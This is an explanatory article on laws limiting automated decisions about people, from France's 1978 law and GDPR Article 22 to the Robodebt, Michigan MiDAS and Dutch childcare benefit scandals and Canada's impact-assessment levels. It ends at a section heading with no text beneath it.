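# When decisions may be delegated to machines, and the right to reject the result

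## How law came to limit automated decisions

In automated decision-making, software makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, platforms to suspend accounts, and public offices to calculate benefits and fines. An organization that lets a machine make such a decision, or a decisive part of one, delegates it but remains responsible for the outcome. Lawmakers have limited this kind of delegation since the late 1970s. Their best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Other countries have since copied parts of it or turned away from it.

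The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that then advised on EU data protection law, used online loan applications to show which decisions count as solely automated in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). At one bank, software builds a profile of the applicant, and a loan officer reads it and decides. This is decision support, meaning machine output that a human is supposed to weigh before deciding. At another bank, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives a refusal before anyone at the bank has looked at the case. This is a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement. The first bank has to meet only the ordinary duties of data protection law, such as having a lawful basis and keeping its data accurate. The second also needs one of a few special permissions.

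Whether a decision counts as automated does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A fine that an authority issues purely on the evidence of a speed camera is an automated decision, even though nobody has profiled the driver. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person such as their reliability, economic situation or performance at work. The Working Party explained that a speeding fine would involve profiling if the authority monitored the driver's habits over time and based the amount on them.

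### France in 1978

In 1974 the French press revealed a government project named SAFARI, which would have used the social security number as a single identifier across all public files, making them easy to link. People feared that the state could now organise "la chasse aux Français", a hunt for the French. The government temporarily forbade its departments to link any more files without the prime minister's permission, and it appointed a commission of twelve to propose rules. The resulting law of 6 January 1978 created France's data protection authority, the CNIL, which recounted this history in its *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés* (1980).

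The SAFARI dispute was about linking files, but the law also covered decisions. Under Article 2, a court ruling that involved an assessment of human conduct could not be based on an automated process that defined the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions of that kind, the article only prohibited using such a process as the *sole* basis. A judge therefore could not use the profile as a reason for a ruling, while a ministry or a bank could rely on one if it also relied on something else. This already distinguished decision support from solely automated decisions, but the article did not specify how much else the decision had to rest on. Article 3 added a right for everyone to know and contest both the information and the reasoning in any automated process whose results were used against them.

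The French Parliament seems to have been serious about limiting automated decisions. In January 1980 it abolished a national file on drivers that, according to the CNIL, had been the first to give legal standing to the notion of a profile.

### The 1995 directive

Few countries followed France before the EU acted. Bygrave (2000) counted less than a handful with anything similar in *Minding the machine*, a legal analysis of the European rule. The European Commission proposed its version in 1990 and gave two reasons. The first was that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and they lose the chance to do so if a powerful institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. The second was that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists call this tendency to follow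 a machine's advice, even when there is good reason not to, automation bias.

The second worry is that people who take part in a decision will rely too heavily on the machine. The rule the EU adopted doesn't address this, because it covers only decisions in which people take no real part. European law has had this gap ever since, and many later disputes have been about decisions the rule leaves out.

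Article 15 of the directive (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1995) required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Such decisions were still allowed under a law that contained safeguards. They were also allowed for contracts, provided that the person got what they had asked for or had some protection, such as a chance to give their point of view. Article 12 gave people a right to know the logic behind these automated decisions.

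Bygrave found the contract exception odd. An applicant might happily accept a loan from a fully automated service even though the program did not account for facts that would have qualified the applicant for a larger loan on better terms. Because the bank had granted the request, the exception could apply, and the applicant would then have no right to object.

The word "solely" also needed interpretation. Taken strictly, it would cover no decisions, since people write the programs. Bygrave proposed a workable reading in which a decision is solely automated if no person exercises real influence on its outcome, even if an official signs the printout without reading it.

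On Bygrave's analysis, the right was worth rather little to someone who used it. A member state could comply by letting people object to automated decisions, which could then continue for everyone who did not object. If an objection succeeded, the controller (the body that decides why and how personal data are processed) had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. The right to know the logic behind a decision was stronger than it seems, because an organisation has to understand and document its software before it can explain it.

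### Article 22, step by step

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and Article 22 took over from Article 15. The drafters kept the outline of the old article, added explicit consent as a third exception, and explicitly included human intervention as a safeguard. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply: the case must involve a decision, automated processing alone must have produced it, and its effects on the person must be legal or similarly significant.

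The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges read the word broadly, drawing on recital 71, part of the explanatory text that precedes the regulation's articles. According to the recital, a decision "may include a measure", and its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The Working Party's guidance has become the usual starting point for interpreting "solely". Under it, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In the impact assessment that the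 GDPR requires for risky processing, the controller should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

This test is sensible but hard to apply. If a loan officer agrees with the software in 99 cases out of 100, the software may be very good, or the officer may have stopped checking its results. The Working Party set no minimum time per case and no rate at which a reviewer should disagree, so a regulator has to look at what the officer sees on the screen, whether the bank's rules allow the officer to override the software's output, and what happens to an officer who does.

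The third condition is easier to apply to legal effects, such as the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a housing or child benefit, or a refusal of entry at the border. The Working Party admitted that it was difficult to be precise about "similarly" significant effects. It asked whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places could all qualify. Most targeted advertising would not. The Working Party gave the example of a fashion advert shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But repeated adverts for high-interest loans might qualify if they were aimed at a person known to be in financial trouble.

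Where all three conditions hold, the controller needs one of the exceptions.

- **Contract.** The decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Working Party took "necessary" to exclude cases where a less intrusive method would achieve the same end. Its own illustration is fairly generous to business, though: an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up the shortlist.
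- **Law.** EU or national law may authorise the decision, if that law also lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed to it.

A controller may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and with safeguards in either case. Children are less clearly protected. Under Recital 71, automated decisions should not concern a child, but the article itself does not repeat this, and the Working Party concluded that there was no absolute ban. It advised controllers that, as a rule, they should not rely on the exceptions to justify such decisions about children, but it left room for cases such as protecting a child's welfare.

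A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must give the person at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law permits the automated decision, that law must supply the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include the same three. Under the Working Party's guidance, the reviewer needs the power to change the result and should assess all the data afresh, including anything the person has added. This review takes place after the machine has decided and is a condition for being allowed to automate the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a human weighs the case beforehand, as the loan officer does in the opening example.

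To contest a refusal, people need some information about it. Articles 13 to 15 oblige the controller to disclose that automated decisions take place and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and since recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding by themselves, lawyers have argued about whether a right to an explanation exists. In the Working Party's credit example, the lender tells the applicant which main characteristics it considered (the application form, past arrears, public records of fraud or insolvency), where the information came from and why it was relevant, and whom to contact to have the refusal reconsidered. The Working Party did not ask controllers to disclose the algorithm.

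### A ban, or a right that someone has to invoke?

Article 22 opens with a "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, but for years it was unclear whether this was a right to object or a ban. Under a right to object, a bank could let software decide until an applicant protested. A ban would make even the first refusal unlawful unless an exception covered it. Only a ban would protect applicants who never learn how the bank reached its decision, since they wouldn't know to object.

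The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR favours reading it as a right that individuals must invoke rather than a ban. The article uses the word "right", appears in the chapter on the rights of individuals, and derives from an earlier provision that Bygrave had read the same way. EU lawmakers could have written an explicit ban, as they did in their parallel rules for the police from the same year, which require member states to have such decisions "prohibited" unless a law authorises them.

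The Working Party nevertheless read Article 22 as a general prohibition. It pointed out that other provisions in the same chapter, such as the duty to inform people, bind the controller without anyone having to ask. It noted that recital 71 lists the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which would be unnecessary if they were allowed by default. It also argued that a right to object would make the consent exception meaningless, because nobody can object to something and consent to it at once. But the exception could simply mean that people who consent give up their right to object. A stronger argument is that if Article 22 gave only a right to object, the contract and consent exceptions would take nothing away from anyone, because an objection would bring in a human and people whose cases fall under those exceptions can demand one anyway.

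In December 2023 the CJEU sided with the regulators, holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle" that the individual does not have to invoke. The passage is short and the case mainly concerned another question, but the judges relied on it when they said that an activity covered by the article is unlawful unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the European Commission later tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a ban, and since February 2026 Britain has permitted most automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards.

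### What general guidelines add

While European regulators were working out the meaning of "solely", AI researchers and international bodies were writing their own principles. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, promotes the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Under the principle on human control, humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should also choose the objectives.

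In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers what this would mean in practice. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene replied that it was unclear what would count as a violation, since people build AI systems and so have, in some sense, delegated every decision those systems make. He gave the example of a walking robot, whose operator does not choose where each foot lands but has agreed to let the machine choose. Open-ended tasks make delegation harder to limit. A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money on it, because both people take that for granted. Greene asked how anyone could delegate something to a flexible machine without delegating everything. The philosopher Patrick Lin did not think that people need meaningful control over everything they do. He said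 that how much they need depends on the decision, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when they have none.

The principle gives a choice to those who delegate a decision but does not protect the people affected by it, such as the applicant in the loan example. If a bank's directors vote to let software settle every application, with no appeal, the bank complies fully because its directors have chosen whether and how to delegate.

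UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took up the subject at its General Conference in Paris in November 2021. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted the resulting *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2021), which makes it far more official than the Asilomar list. The sixth of its ten principles is "human oversight and determination", and others cover proportionality, transparency and accountability. The oversight principle does not specify who must review a refused loan, how soon, or with what power to override the software. It leaves those details to national law, and the UK National Commission for UNESCO describes the recommendation as a strong call to governments to set up the legal frameworks.

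### The tools

Governments that acted on that call, or long before it, use a fairly small set of tools, and most laws combine several.

| Tool | How it works | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | Nobody may automate the decision unless a listed ground applies | The controller, before it starts |
| Limit on scope | Lawmakers allow machines to decide only certain matters, or keep certain matters for people | The legislature, in advance |
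| Required human involvement | A person with authority, information and time weighs the case before the result takes effect | The controller, in every case |
| Notice and explanation | The controller tells people that a machine decides, and on what basis | The controller, at the outset or on request |
| Refusal, opt-out or appeal | The person affected keeps the machine from deciding, rejects its result, or has a human decide again | The person affected |

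The French rule of 1978 on court judgments was an early limit on the scope of automated decisions, and France's current rules for public bodies still limit scope. Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban with exceptions, and it includes elements of most of the other types of limit in the table.

The last row covers three rights that are easy to confuse. With an opt-out, the person tells the controller in advance not to let a machine decide. A right to refuse applies once there is a result, and means that the controller may not apply it or must have a human make the decision again. With an appeal, the decision usually stands until somebody has reviewed it, which matters a good deal to a person who has lost an income. People can use these rights only if they know that a machine was involved, so if a legislature grants them without a duty of notice, many people will never find out that they could use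 them.

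## Australia's Robodebt and other automated debt systems

Australians who receive welfare payments can appeal against a debt free of charge, first within the government department and then to an independent tribunal. Between 2015 and 2019, the government raised unlawful debts against several hundred thousand of them under a program that became known as Robodebt. People who took their cases to the tribunal often won, but the government kept calculating debts the same way for everyone else.

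### How averaging created false debts

In Australia, how much income support a person can receive depends on what they earn each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight is entitled to help for it, even if they were well paid a few months earlier. Recipients therefore declared their earnings each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers gave the Australian Taxation Office only a total for a longer period, which could be the whole financial year.

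According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, the department took the employer's income total from the tax office, divided it evenly over the period, and compared the result with the income the person had declared. If the averaged income was higher, the department treated the difference as a sign of overpayment and required the person to explain it.

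Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses their job and receives benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. Dividing A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for every fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

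This person owes nothing but now appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, making a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

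If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging would have given the right answer here, because it would have spread the A$26,000 over only the 13 fortnights worked. But employers only had to give the financial year, and even exact dates would not help a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, pointed out the mistake in 2017, and recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking that "they can't possibly have done that".

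### The checks the department removed

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment, and gave them to compliance officers. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

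Robodebt changed this, as a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later described. According to the overview of the commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department began treating the employer's total as the primary evidence and could raise a debt on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The department designed the process to run online with as little staff involvement as possible, because most of the expected savings depended on that. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that the first online version had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

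The department also reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously gathered evidence that a debt existed, but recipients now had to show that it did not, for earnings going back up to five years. But the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell an old boss that they had been on welfare. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

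Many people never responded, often because the department had written to an old address. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging. Responding did not always prevent it, because some people logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

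An official who applied Robodebt's averaging rule by hand would have produced the same false debts. The department ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's total if the recipient did not respond. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thought it "a stretch" to call Robodebt automated decision-making at all, since the department had mostly automated an existing process by withdrawing human investigation from it. The older process was safer because officers looked for better evidence before they decided. Automation also greatly increased the number of people affected. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

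### Why appeals did not stop the scheme

Australia relies heavily on merits review, a strong form of human review. A tribunal takes the place of the original decision-maker, reconsiders all the evidence along with any new evidence, and makes its own binding decision. But Carney calculated that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached the tribunal.

The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, so recipients could not easily see what to challenge. Before they could appeal to the tribunal, the department required them to go through two internal reviews, one by the original decision-maker and one by a more senior officer. It also routinely delayed or refused to issue the formal decision that the law required for an external appeal. Someone who disputed a debt could therefore spend months dealing with the department without gaining the right to go to the tribunal.

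Recipients who reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Carney counted around 210 rulings against Robodebt at the tribunal's first level. The department corrected the debt in each case but did not change its method. It never appealed any of these rulings to the second level, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public. First-level rulings were unpublished, so most recipients and their advisers did not know that the tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging. The Canberra Times reported in *Like reading your own obituary* that the royal commission found the silence had "shielded" the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, from bad publicity.

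The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a Federal Court judge who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship Robodebt caused if it had followed the tribunal's decisions or, where it disagreed with them, asked a court to settle the law. Individual appeals are a poor way to correct a program that applies one faulty rule to everybody, unless somebody is obliged to act on what the appeals reveal.

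The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, did not stop the scheme either. During the first inquiry, in 2017, the Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion that income averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice and received a 2014 opinion to the contrary, but chose not to question the scheme's legality in the published report. Ministers then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

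### How the scheme ended

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero using other evidence, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, for advice. He confirmed in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady fortnightly earnings. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

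According to Beach, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people, partly by deducting it from their current benefits and taking their tax refunds. Carney gives higher counts, 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, so the number of people affected is less certain than the sums. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected on averaged debts and cancel the rest.

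The royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and officials told two ministers in early 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. Yet the proposal to Cabinet said that no legislation was required and, falsely, that there would be no change in how income was assessed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently reversed. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the scheme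 ended.

These findings reopened the question of compensation. An earlier class action had ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million. Documents the commission made public then allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or to have been recklessly indifferent to it. No court has ruled on that allegation, because the government agreed in 2025 to settle again. Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 and said the misfeasance case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

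The new settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government collected money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Most others can take A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, and the resulting payment may include up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

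About 125,000 people registered, and the total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Ministers had expected the original package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the department's successor. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the debts arose.

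### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, the unemployment agency of the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Unlike Robodebt, which alleged overpayments, MiDAS also decided whether people had committed fraud. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and sent a questionnaire to people whose records did not match. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. If they did not respond within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud by default. Many had stopped receiving benefits long before and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency sent the questionnaires.

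The claimants in the federal case *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* also described a form of averaging. They said MiDAS spread a person's earnings over a three-month quarter and treated claimants as dishonest if they had reported no income for some of those weeks. After a fraud finding, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

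In 2016 Michigan reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement, and 93 per cent were wrong. A later, larger review also covered findings in which staff had taken some part. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the fully automated findings and 44 per cent of the others. The difference suggests that staff prevented some errors, though the two groups may not have contained similar cases. An error rate of 44 per cent is still extremely high for accusations of fraud, and it shows that some human involvement can be a weak safeguard.

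The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. Later that year, the state agreed to pay US$20 million. Michigan also changed its unemployment law so that the agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently conclude that the claimant acted intentionally. This rule is more exact than a general call for human oversight because it specifies what the person has to decide.

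### The Dutch officials who did not know why

In the Netherlands, human review was part of the design. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model, nominally as decision support, to give childcare benefit applications a risk score. Officials then reviewed the files with the highest scores by hand.

Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high risk score. They therefore could not check whether the reason was sound, or see that one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. They may have had the authority and time for meaningful involvement, but without this information they were prone to automation bias.

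The reviews could ruin families. Officials stopped payments while they investigated. They also reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors such as a missing signature, under a strict reading of the law that the courts accepted until 2019. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The model selected only some of these families, because the tax authority also investigated all the customers of certain childcare agencies together. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that year the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

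The fault in the Dutch case is harder to detect than the one in Robodebt. A Robodebt recipient with good records could show that the arithmetic was wrong, but a Dutch parent whose papers contained a small mistake had no comparable way to show that the file should never have been selected. Carney would deny such a parent an individual appeal against the selection, arguing that a model which chooses cases for investigation does no more than a human investigator who sets priorities. Regulators would instead check these models for systematic bias. That remedy seems too narrow if the investigation itself leads officials to stop the payments.

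### What Australia has changed

Australia has done the most to repair its appeals system. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024 and can publish anonymised reasons for its welfare decisions. A panel of senior members can give rulings that other members must consider. The tribunal's president must also report systemic problems to ministers, agencies or the Administrative Review Council, a revived advisory body. A department has three months to report what it has done about a referral.

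A 2024 case, *FTXB*, tested the new arrangements almost immediately. A senior panel of the old tribunal found fault with the way the Department of Social Services had allocated earnings to benefit fortnights. Carney credits officials with suspending debt recovery reasonably promptly, and the new tribunal made the issue its first systemic referral. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department had announced it would review the affected debts under its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. Tribunal decisions are now harder to hide, but a department can still disagree with one and keep applying its own interpretation.

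From April 2022, the automated welfare system that penalised unemployed people for missing their obligations no longer matched the legislation, but it kept cancelling payments. The tribunal did not discover this fault either. The responsible department eventually noticed it and paused the cancellations.

Reform of the law on automation has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. The commission said that people affected by a decision should have a clear path to review, departments should explain their automated processes in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

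The government agreed in 2023 to consider such a framework (Brookes, *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*). It consulted the public from November 2024 and received more than 40 submissions (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026 it again named the framework as a priority and put the Attorney-General in charge (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September, the independent MP Kate Chaney announced a private member's bill (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would require transparency, human oversight and review rights across federal agencies (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. Any such law would also have to settle whether to set limits before a system starts, as Canada,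 Germany and France do.

### The disclosure duty from 10 December 2026

One new duty does have a starting date. Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to add a disclosure rule, Privacy Principle 1.7, which takes effect on 10 December 2026 and binds businesses as well as government agencies. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making* sets out three conditions for the duty to apply:

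- An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists three things the organisation must then add to its privacy policy: the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make on their own, and the kinds of decisions they substantially contribute to. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty covers every relevant decision made after the starting date, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

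Australia's transparency obligation goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it can also cover decision support. An Australian bank would probably have to disclose that its loan officers use machine-made profiles to help them decide. The obligation's boundary is still uncertain. The privacy regulator asked for views on it in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), published in May, and planned to issue guidance in September.

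The duty is also weak because an organisation only has to describe kinds of decisions in a general document that few people read. It does not have to tell an individual that a program has decided their case, or explain how the program works. In the case of Robodebt, the department could have complied by stating that it used tax data and software to identify and calculate welfare debts, without mentioning averaging. Carney notes that by March 2018 every interested Australian knew the debts involved some crude automation, but the details remained secret. The commission's proposal to open the business rules to independent experts would have been more useful, since anyone who saw the rule could have checked it against the requirement to use actual fortnightly income.

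Privacy Principle 1.7 does not give people a right to refuse an automated decision or to have a person make it again. A welfare recipient who wants either must still request an internal review and then apply to the tribunal.

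## Limits set in advance in Canada, Germany and France

The Australian government had already collected hundreds of millions of dollars through Robodebt when it conceded in court that the scheme's method was unlawful. Canada, Germany and France try to settle some of the legal questions before a system handles its first real case. Canadian departments must score the risks of their systems, and a higher score brings more duties. German law does not allow full automation of decisions in which an official has a choice to make. France lets public bodies automate more freely, but sets conditions on what they disclose, how they handle appeals and what kind of algorithm they use.

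### Which Canadian systems need an assessment

Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which federal departments have had to follow since April 2020. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the new requirements, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that builds software for governments.

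Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive also covers decision support. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must comply if its software scores a client, summarises a file for an officer or filters job applicants, even if an officer makes the final decision. Software that uses fixed rules rather than AI is also covered if it assists or replaces somebody's judgment. The directive does not cover a program that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, or calculates a cost from a published formula. Officials running a scheme like Robodebt might have argued that averaging was only a calculation, although it replaced an officer's judgment about whether a debt existed.

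The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which Button describes as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software, is exempt under its founding statute. National security systems are also exempt, though the government asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

### How answers become a level

A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and publishes the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions include whether the algorithm's results can be explained, whether the system uses personal information, and how long the effects of a decision last.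 The mitigation questions include whom the department consulted, whether it keeps an audit trail, and how clients can challenge a decision.

The risk points add up to a raw score. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score. A department with 61 deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

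- **Level I**, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- **Level II**, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- **Level III**, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- **Level IV**, very high impact: 76 per cent or more

Suppose a department plans a rent supplement for low-income tenants. A model trained on past cases compares each application with tax records and scanned leases, then grants or refuses the money. In a second design, the same model can only approve applications and passes all others to an officer. The maximum scores in this table are real, and the rest are invented.

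| Risk area | Maximum | Model grants or refuses | Model can only approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 | 18 |
| Data | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| Raw score | 169 | 96 | 83 |
| Share of maximum | 100% | 57% | 49% |
| Level | | III | II |

The department has 50 mitigation points, so neither design gets the deduction. The first design falls in Level III, where an officer must make every final decision, so the department could not run it as planned. Removing the model's power to refuse lowers the impact score most, because a tenant the model does not approve then faces a delay instead of losing the money. That change alone brings the system down to Level II, where software may decide without an officer.

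The department could also reach Level II without changing the model. If it consulted more people and documented more safeguards, raising its mitigation score from 50 to 62, the first design's score would fall from 96 to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum. The model could then keep refusing tenants with no officer involved. The added safeguards may well be useful, but the scoring does not require that a person review refusals.

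The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious on mitigation questions, but on risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not finding out the answer.

### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the 2025 amendments, sets out the duties at each level.

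| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | The notice must also direct people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
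| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Human involvement | Software may decide; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |

The individual explanation has to cover the main factors behind the result and how officers used the system's output. This is more than the Article 29 Working Party asked of European lenders, because it explains the decision itself as well as the system's general logic. The draft also extended notice to Level I, where the previous version of the directive required none.

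Peer reviewers can be paid contractors or come from government, universities or non-governmental organisations. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions the review also selects the reviewers. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, so outsiders can at least see what the reviewers examined.

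None of the four levels gives people a right to opt out or to have a human decide again. Departments must tell clients how they can challenge a decision, and the draft added that the ways to do so must be timely, effective and easy to access. If a Level II system refuses someone a benefit, they therefore depend on whatever appeal the benefit's own legislation provides.

### A study permit system at Level II

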